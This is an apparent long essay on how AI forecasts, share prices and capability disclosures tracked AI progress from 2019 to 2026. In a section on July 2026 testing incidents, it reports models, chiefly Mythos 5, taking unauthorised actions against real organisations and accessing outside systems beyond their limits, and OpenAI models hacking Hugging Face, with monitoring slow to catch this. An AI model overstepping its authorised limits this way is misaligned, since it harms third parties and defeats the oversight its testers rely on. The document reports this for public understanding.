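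AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. In May 2025 a Google model solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. In 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, solved four of the six Olympiad problems, including one rated 40. Epoch AI concluded that the main achievement in solving the five was reliability, since the models had one attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

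That makes the gold a poor measure of how far AI had advanced by the summer of 2025, because in a year with the usual two hard problems the same models might have won only silver. The mix of problems does less to excuse the forecasts of 2022. The earlier successes that made the gold unsurprising to Epoch AI also came after the tournament, and sooner than most participants had expected. Because a medal depends on reaching a threshold, luck with the problems can move the date by a year or so, but it can't account for a forecast that gave the event a 2.3% chance.

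### The predictions for 2025

People who followed AI closely made better forecasts over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, but usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better than people, far sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

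| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
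| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. The forecast gains look larger than they were, because OpenAI's new o3 model raised the record on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7% at about the time of the survey. The organisers did not update the starting figures until some weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents were working from old ones.

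Respondents forecast well whether or not they expected human-level machines soon. Those who expected them after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant. The group had a shorter period to forecast than the tournament's participants, and could extrapolate from a fast trend.

The survey was least successful at predicting how companies and the public would behave. Some respondents thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, because a good score would suggest that a model was dangerous and attract scrutiny. They had confused what models would be able to do with what companies would admit.

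Forecasts of OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were followed a similar pattern. Respondents gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its cybersecurity rating from low to medium and a 65% chance that it would do the same for models acting autonomously, and it did both. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it also did. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to be able to invent a new threat. But a model could also be rated high for giving useful help to someone with basic training, and they had wrongly expected models to fall short of that too.

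The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct one, $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion.

By contrast, respondents, who thought about AI every day, overestimated how soon the public would worry about it. They expected more than three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem as actually did.

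### The same people, nine months later

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, so it can't tell whether individual researchers changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in the summer of 2025, repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help distinguish real changes of opinion from noise.

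In its first round, the panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel answered the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

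The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are modest, but many individual forecasts moved further, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one level. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, moved about twice as far and almost caught up with them.

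The panel also estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined it as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if so, an even chance by 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable with the AI Impacts dates, since the definition leaves out physical work. The panellists were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so their dates include the time they expect their colleagues to take to recognise it.

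One of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 almost came true while the panel was still answering. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human expert. In April 2026 the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the change that panellists had expected over eight months had arrived in less than three weeks.

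### Forecasts against results in 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with the results up to October 2026. Todd is a member of the panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a stake in the answer, but he also scored his own forecasts and found several too slow. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel predicted, and 97% in 2030. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

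Todd blames two mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also thought in percentage points. On a benchmark where scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A score that starts at 1% needs five doublings to reach 32%, and fewer than two more to reach the top. A forecaster who expects the same number of points every year will be too slow for most of that time. (Real scores tend to flatten out near the top, so the rule eventually fails in the other direction.)

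Todd estimates that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and he suggests that what they said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen months. They had an interest in making large claims, as Rosenblatt and the Navy had in 1958, but this time a reader who dismissed their forecasts as salesmanship would have been less accurate than one who roughly doubled the time they predicted.

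The comparison probably exaggerates how slow forecasters were in general. A forecast for the end of 2026 or for 2030 can be shown to be too low before that date, as the one for FrontierMath was, but it can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Forecasts for the end of 2025 don't have this problem, and their results were more mixed. Forecasters had expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI by then, and the figure was 5.7%. Most also expected little effect on economic output and employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there had been no large effect.

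The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published it as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Todd reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics until about 2054. The examples were the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. The forecast in the 2023 survey was about 2050, 27 years away, so opinion had not moved earlier, although the two figures may not be calculated in the same way.

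AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis as solved by AI too. The researchers had made their forecast less than two years before the Navier–Stokes result, and their date was 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%.

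The panel's forecast was better, though less precise. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which is consistent with an early success. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less.

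## DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, 2025 and 2026: share prices came to react within days

Share prices reflect investors' views every trading day, whereas researchers are surveyed only every year or so. By 2025 investors were sometimes repricing companies within days of a model's release, and in February 2026 IBM's shares fell 13% on the day a blog post appeared. Investors had taken up to five years to notice what AlexNet meant for Nvidia. The shorter delay could mean that they had learned to judge AI, or only that they were watching it more closely.

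### Two Chinese models

DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Each came close to the best American models when it appeared. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared market prices around the two releases.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 January 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Closing prices compared | 24 and 27 January | 15 and 17 July |
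| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology firms) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (an index of chip makers) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

The DeepSeek column covers only one trading day, Monday 27 January 2025, because 24 January was a Friday. Monday was the fifth trading day after the release, so investors had already had most of a week to sell. The Kimi K3 column covers the day of the release and the day after.

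Both periods fell in an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were already marking down chip makers and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga warns that this news could have made the effect of a release look larger or smaller than it was, so the models may have had less or more effect than the falls suggest. Chip shares fell 5.8% in July although nothing about Kimi K3 suggested that AI would need fewer chips, so other news probably explains a good part of the falls in the July column.

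### Cost in January, competition in July

In January 2025 investors seem to have reacted more to R1's reported cost than to its abilities. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science benchmarks. DeepSeek charged $0.55 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $2.19 for a million of output, about a twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. It estimated that training the base model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. Outside estimates of training costs were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

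Analysts had assumed that better AI would need far more chips. If DeepSeek's figures were right, it would need fewer than they had assumed, so Nvidia was worth less and companies that buy chips should have gained. Meta's shares rose, but shares in Alphabet, another large buyer, fell.

DeepSeek had published the cost figure that apparently alarmed investors on 27 December 2024, in its technical report on the base model. Investors therefore reacted seven days after R1's release and 31 days after the figure was published. The costs were mostly DeepSeek's own claims, and four days after the fall the research firm SemiAnalysis published an analysis questioning them.

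Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi K3, made no such claim. It charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used many more tokens than most models to reach an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third, and running the full set of tests cost $2,437, only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taboga concludes that investors had learned of another good supplier at the existing price, which mainly hurts other suppliers. Shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which depend heavily on selling models, fell the most. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by only 0.7% and 1.3%.

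Zhipu's model GLM-5.2 fits this explanation poorly. It was more than five times as fast as Kimi K3 and cost less than a third as much to run through the same tests, so customers who had chosen it to save money had little reason to leave. But until July it had been the highest-scoring open-weight model, and investors may have valued Zhipu for that position.

Investors may have reacted sooner in July because they remembered January 2025. Kimi K3 was also easier to judge, because its price was public and Artificial Analysis published its score the day after the release. In January 2025 investors had to decide whether to believe DeepSeek's account of its own costs. Two cases are too few to separate these explanations.

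### What happened to demand for chips

Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 because they expected AI to need fewer chips were wrong about the following year. The company's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026.

If a new method cuts the computing needed per token to a tenth, demand for chips still grows as long as people use more than ten times as many tokens. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, weekly use rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at the time of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 110 times as many. Use of closed models from the four leading American laboratories rose almost fortyfold, even though their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

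Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and part of its growth must come from new customers finding the service. Nvidia's revenue also doesn't prove that selling its shares in January 2025 was foolish, because weaker demand for chips had become more plausible by then, even though it did not happen.

Investors may have overreacted to Kimi K3 too. Within days Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, so some would-be customers had to stay with its rivals. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index.

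### Sixty-five releases

R1 and Kimi K3 attracted attention because share prices fell, so they can't show how investors respond to a typical release. Borri and colleagues avoided this problem by listing major releases from March 2024 to March 2026 whether or not prices had moved. They counted 29 from five "frontier" developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other companies.

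They measured a firm's exposure to AI from its share price. First they combined the weekly growth in OpenRouter's tokens, spending and users into a single index of AI use. Then, for each firm, they estimated

r = a + β × AI + b × M + e

over 13 weeks, where r is the firm's weekly return, AI is the index, M is the market's return, a is a constant and e is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The firm's exposure is β, which is high if its shares tend to do well in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. Before each release they ranked all firms by β and compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth.

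From the day of a frontier release to the fifth trading day after it, the most exposed firms gained 1.7 percentage points more than the least exposed. For other releases, the gap was 1.0 point. Both gaps shrink after adjusting for other influences on share prices.

| Allowing for | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73 points (t = 3.3) | 0.98 points (t = 2.6) |
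| The whole market | 1.23 (2.1) | 0.71 (1.8) |
| Five common factors, such as firm size and profitability | 0.75 (1.4) | 0.24 (0.7) |
| Those five and momentum | 0.93 (1.8) | 0.25 (0.7) |

Momentum is the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. The t-statistic compares an estimate with its margin of error, and researchers usually look for a value of about 2 or more. With the fullest set of controls, the frontier gap shrinks by about half and is only weakly significant, and the gap for other releases can't be distinguished from zero.

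Even the frontier figure is probably less certain than it looks. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so the study counts nearly the same week of trading twice. Some of the 1.7 points would also have appeared without any release. In weeks with no frontier release, the most exposed firms still beat the least exposed by 0.34 points, or about 0.4 points over a six-day window.

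The gap reached about 3.5 points between five days before a frontier release and ten days after it, and part of that came before the announcement. Some investors may have known what was coming. Björkegren (2026) notes in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that a prediction market on the timing of GPT-5 began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before OpenAI released the model. For releases that investors expected, the delay is close to zero or negative.

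The length of the window matters for R1. American markets were closed on 20 January 2025, so the count of trading days starts on the 21st and the six-day window ends on the 28th, one day after the fall in share prices. The two-day window that Borri and colleagues also tried would have missed the fall.

By their measure, retailers had the highest exposure of any industry and technology firms averaged close to zero. AppLovin, which makes advertising software, had the highest exposure in the S&P 500, and the chip designer AMD was among the lowest. The ChatGPT study instead scored the tasks that a firm's staff do, and the two measures are almost unrelated, so the finding that AI-exposed firms gained means something different in each study.

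### Software shares in early 2026

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an AI agent that carries out office tasks of many steps by itself. By 23 February an index of American software and services companies had lost 25% of its value, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* in the newsletter The Batch. The sharpest falls followed particular announcements.

| Anthropic's announcement | Fall in share prices | Gap |
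|---|---|---|
| Friday 30 January: 11 plug-ins that adapt Cowork to legal, sales, finance and other work | Tuesday 3 February: LegalZoom −19.7%, RELX −14%, Wolters Kluwer about −13% | 4 days |
| Friday 20 February: a tool that finds and fixes security flaws in software | By Monday 23 February: CrowdStrike and other security firms | 3 days at most |
| Monday 23 February: a blog post on modernising COBOL programs | The same day: IBM −13.2% | none |

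Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered the plug-ins on the day they came out. Two trading days later, shares in publishers of legal databases fell the most. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) quoted a portfolio manager, Mike Archibald, saying that the market sometimes "shoots first and asks questions later". Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026) reported that the selling had begun before that Tuesday and continued into Wednesday. On 24 February Anthropic announced links between Cowork and the products of companies it seemed to threaten, including Salesforce and Intuit. Software shares jumped but did not make up their earlier losses.

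IBM sells help with updating programs written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Banks, insurers and governments still run these programs on IBM's mainframe computers, but few programmers now know COBOL, so updating the programs is slow and expensive. Anthropic wrote that with AI a team could do the job "in quarters instead of years". Thomas (2026), in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, reported the fall in IBM's share price the same day.

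But the ability was not new. Oreskovic (2026), in *IBM gets a taste of the Anthropic treatment*, pointed out that IBM already offered its own AI tools for modernising COBOL. On 21 August 2025, Anthropic had also held a public webinar on using its coding agent to modernise old systems. Investors reacted less than a day after the blog post, but 186 days after the webinar.

### Attention or understanding?

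If investors had been judging the ability itself, the webinars should have moved prices about as much as the blog post did. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, offers a rough test of this, following 31 American-listed firms. Eight of them, including IBM, sell services for old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that rely on such systems, and seven are large software and cloud companies included for comparison.

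Around another Anthropic webinar, on 27 January 2026, shares in the eight service firms fell 2.2% relative to the comparison group, with no more trading than usual. Around 24 February, a day after the blog post, they fell 6.4% in much heavier trading. IBM accounts for about a quarter of that average fall. Trading rose just as much in the comparison group, whose business had little to do with COBOL. Gong calls this a broad "attention shock".

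Nearly all of the 6.4% came on 23 February, the day of the blog post. Over the two days from the 24th, the service firms fell only 0.9%.

The banks and insurers also fell, by 2.6%, although cheaper modernisation ought to save them money in the long run. Gong scored each firm by how often its official filings mentioned COBOL, mainframes and similar terms, and firms with high scores did not clearly fall further than the rest. Data on 31 firms over a few days of trading is not strong evidence, but it fits better with investors reacting to a headline than with investors having worked out which firms depended on old software.

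Each time, though, investors sold businesses that the news could plausibly hurt, and did so within days. In January 2025 they sold chip makers, in February 2026 they sold service firms more heavily than the banks those firms serve, and in July 2026 they sold companies that depend on selling models. They were less reliable in judging what would happen to total demand, as with Nvidia, and whether the news was new, as with IBM.

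Bond prices are even harder to read as a judgement of AI. If investors came to expect either an enormous boom or a catastrophe, long-term interest rates should rise, because people would have less reason to save. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that American rates instead fell around the releases of leading models, nearly all of them closed. Björkegren repeated the analysis with 47 releases, of which 23 were open-weight. Rates fell by about 0.1 percentage points around a typical closed release and rose by about as much around a typical open one, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Open and closed models use much the same technology, and neither a model's test scores nor its developer's country explained the difference. Bond investors may care about who will profit from AI, or the release dates may coincide with other news.

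It is still unclear whether investors were right about software companies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found that bought software's share of American investment had risen, which does not suggest an industry in decline. But in a survey cited in the paper, 32% of organisations reported skipping at least one software purchase because they could build the tool themselves with AI agents. The survey did not establish how much money the sellers had lost, or whether the home-made tools worked reliably.

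## Disclosures of dangerous capabilities, 2019 to 2026: who was told, and when

In February 2026 investors sold IBM's shares within hours of an Anthropic blog post, but they could react only to what Anthropic chose to publish. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model has a reason to publish nothing, because the news may help people who want to misuse it. DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui private for 110 days while a journal reviewed its paper. A company whose model can break into other people's computers may stay quiet for longer, or tell only a few officials.

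Four dates describe the handling of a dangerous capability: when someone found it, when they told officials, when they told the public, and when somebody acted to reduce the danger. In most cases since 2019, at least one of these dates is missing from the public record.

### GPT-2, February 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor to GPT-3. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, its training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concerns that people might use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or produce spam and abuse automatically.

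As far as the public record shows, officials learned of GPT-2 on the same day as the public. In its announcement, OpenAI asked governments to monitor how quickly such systems were improving and spreading. Four months later, in June, it testified in Congress about AI-generated media, including text.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. The model wrote fluently but sometimes absurdly (OpenAI itself mentioned fires burning under water), and withholding it brought a lot of publicity. Headlines called it too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than anything OpenAI had written. The company had called its decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

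It then released larger versions in stages.

| Date | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November 2019 | 1,558 million | 100% |

OpenAI used the time to look for evidence of danger. In August it reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the best samples, so the model would probably have done worse on its own. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right more than 90% of the time, but OpenAI thought they would need to reach at least 99.9%. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

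OpenAI's delay in releasing the full version of GPT-2 gave little protection. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and Nvidia had trained one about five times as large. When OpenAI released the full version, 264 days after the announcement, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The announcement probably overstated the danger of GPT-2. Its forecast about language models was early by a few years, whereas the newspaper story about the perceptron was early by six decades. The announcement may have made later warnings less credible, though nobody seems to have measured this effect. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it gave both safety and income as reasons for not releasing the model, and anyone who remembered GPT-2 could easily dismiss the safety reason. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that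 staged release and sharing models with outside researchers were both worth repeating.

### Deciding in advance what counts as dangerous

When OpenAI built GPT-2, it had no rule for deciding when a model was too risky to publish, so it had to argue the case afterwards. From 2023 the leading developers wrote such rules in advance. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies. The policies define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, and list the precautions the company will take when a model reaches one.

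Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of increasingly strict precautions, on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model required ASL-3 precautions if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

No company can directly test whether a model helps people acquire biological weapons, since it would have to ask volunteers to build one. Anthropic used substitutes, such as knowledge tests and planning exercises. For Claude Opus 4, volunteers had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model averaged 63%, and those who had only the internet averaged 25%. The groups were small, and someone with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out.

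On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its ASL-3 precautions for the first time. It could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them, as it had for every earlier model, but it had not concluded that the model had crossed it. The precautions were stronger security against theft of the model's weights, and filters to block a narrow range of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

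A company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger can act sooner than one that waits for proof, but it will sometimes guard against a danger that isn't there. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025, when it rated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Respondents to AI Digest's survey had thought such a rating unlikely in 2025, and some of them may have expected the company to wait for proof.

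A developer may still release a model that reaches a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the top level of its scale, and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would have access to the strongest cyber abilities at first. The developer also defines the thresholds, runs the tests and interprets the results.

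### Claude Mythos, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had abilities that could "reshape cybersecurity". It gave the model only to a small group of organisations, called Project Glasswing, so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos resembled OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 in 2019, but outsiders had more evidence to go on. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noted that this count came from the company. But a software's owner can check a reported flaw, whereas in 2019 sceptics and believers alike had to imagine how criminals might use GPT-2.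 Willison, an independent developer, accepted the case for restriction on the day of the announcement, despite any doubts that the reception of GPT-2 had cast on such warnings.

Some banks responded before the public announcement on 7 April. JPMorganChase was one of Anthropic's eleven founding partners, along with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, and the partners must have learned enough to join before then. Other banks, and the many smaller companies outside the project, learned from the announcement.

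The British government moved quickly. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which grew out of the institute announced at the time of the Bletchley summit, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. By 16 April, nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, AISI had published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. Nine days is very little time to test a model and write up the results, so AISI probably had access before the announcement.

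Broader warnings took months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told company boards to make sure their defences would work under pressure. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes the joint statement: "The timeline is not years, it is months." On 27 August, 142 days after the Mythos announcement, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, published an open letter with almost the same estimate, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

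The signatories had a commercial interest in the warning. Several sell security products, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a warning about what their models could do also advertised the models. The Five Eyes agencies had no such interest and had given the same timescale two months earlier, which makes the letter easier to believe.

Acting on the Mythos announcement meant repairing each flaw that the partners found, and every organisation that used the software then had to install the repair. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, told organisations to get ready for many repairs at once, to fix problems that had built up over decades. Anthropic has since opened Project Glasswing to more security teams, which can apply for one of three levels of access.

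### Incidents during testing, July 2026

In July 2026 AISI tested the cyber abilities of several models with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. During the tests, some of the models, chiefly Anthropic's Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, though AISI found no resulting harm. The dates for this case are unusually complete, and most come from AISI's *Incident Report*.

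| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | The unauthorised activity begins |
| 28 July | Security staff notice unusual data leaving a test system, and end all the tests within an hour |
| 4 August | AISI publishes its report |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic publish separate studies of why the model behaved as it did |

The public learned of the incident seven days after the institute did. The 87 days before the October studies were spent on explaining the behaviour, not on keeping the incident quiet. AISI (2026) examined how far alignment failures, in which the model did not keep within the limits it had been given, had contributed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported the company's analysis of the same tests.

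AISI had been slower to recognise the risk beforehand. It had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the tests as they ran, so it took three days for AISI's general security monitoring to pick up the activity. Government specialists in finding dangerous abilities were also using an out-of-date estimate of what the models would do.

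The developers had similar trouble with their own records. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had used AI agents to find the cases in about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each test). The search missed some cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts to send to METR, the outside testing organisation.

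The fourth incident dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. After finding it, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It disclosed the incident and the result of the search on 9 September.

That July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

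### The cryptography disclosure, December 2026

Cryptography protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve without a secret key. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them, though nobody has built one yet. The American standards agency, NIST, has therefore approved post-quantum standards based on different problems, and organisations are slowly switching to them.

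In July Anthropic had openly described, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack on a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures and another on a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried little risk.

The weaknesses that emerged in December did affect methods in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI handled them very differently. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) gives the sequence of events for most of that week.

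| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers call impractical |
| Wednesday 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) urges the most sensitive American networks to switch faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies; eight technology companies support it |
| Thursday 3 December | British officials confirm a separate discovery that affects methods in use |
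| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that each found weaknesses |

In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had made the discoveries separately "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. They said they had told the US government promptly and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. How long they took to tell the government, and then the public, therefore can't be measured.

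In most of the earlier cases policymakers were the last to respond, but this time they were the first outsiders to know. Other governments depended on the Americans to tell them. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told reporters that the agency had heard of the discovery through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the attack published on Monday. He would not name the methods affected.

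Because the findings were secret, the public had to interpret hints. On the Wednesday the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, while it and two other American bodies jointly said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common families of the older methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his remarks with the NSA's. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. Both accounts could be right, because a weakness can reduce the work needed to break a method without making an attack feasible.

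The two official messages were also compatible. Bank accounts were in no immediate danger, but spies can store encrypted messages and read them once they can break the encryption, and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting them. Every month before the switch to new encryption therefore increased the risk to anything that had to stay secret for ten years.

The responses differed mostly in their deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the completion of their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. After the American warning, the NCSC still pointed organisations to its existing timetable, under which they should switch their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that some people had treated these dates as optional and that they were not. About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum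 protection. A 1 January deadline for American national security systems was already approaching (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

### What Bitcoin's price could show

Investors reacted faster than anyone else and with the least information. Bitcoin relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin. On Thursday 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, its price fell almost 14% before recovering some of the loss, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By early Saturday it was below $41,000, about half its price on 4 November, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

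The NSA's warning can't explain all of that. The Korea Times gives a price of about $54,000 after Thursday's partial recovery, still more than 8% down, so Bitcoin was worth about $59,000 before the fall. It must have been worth roughly $82,000 on 4 November. More than half of the loss therefore came before Thursday, when investors were also worrying about interest rates. Some may have been reacting to rumours, since people had been speculating for days that AI was about to crack encryption.

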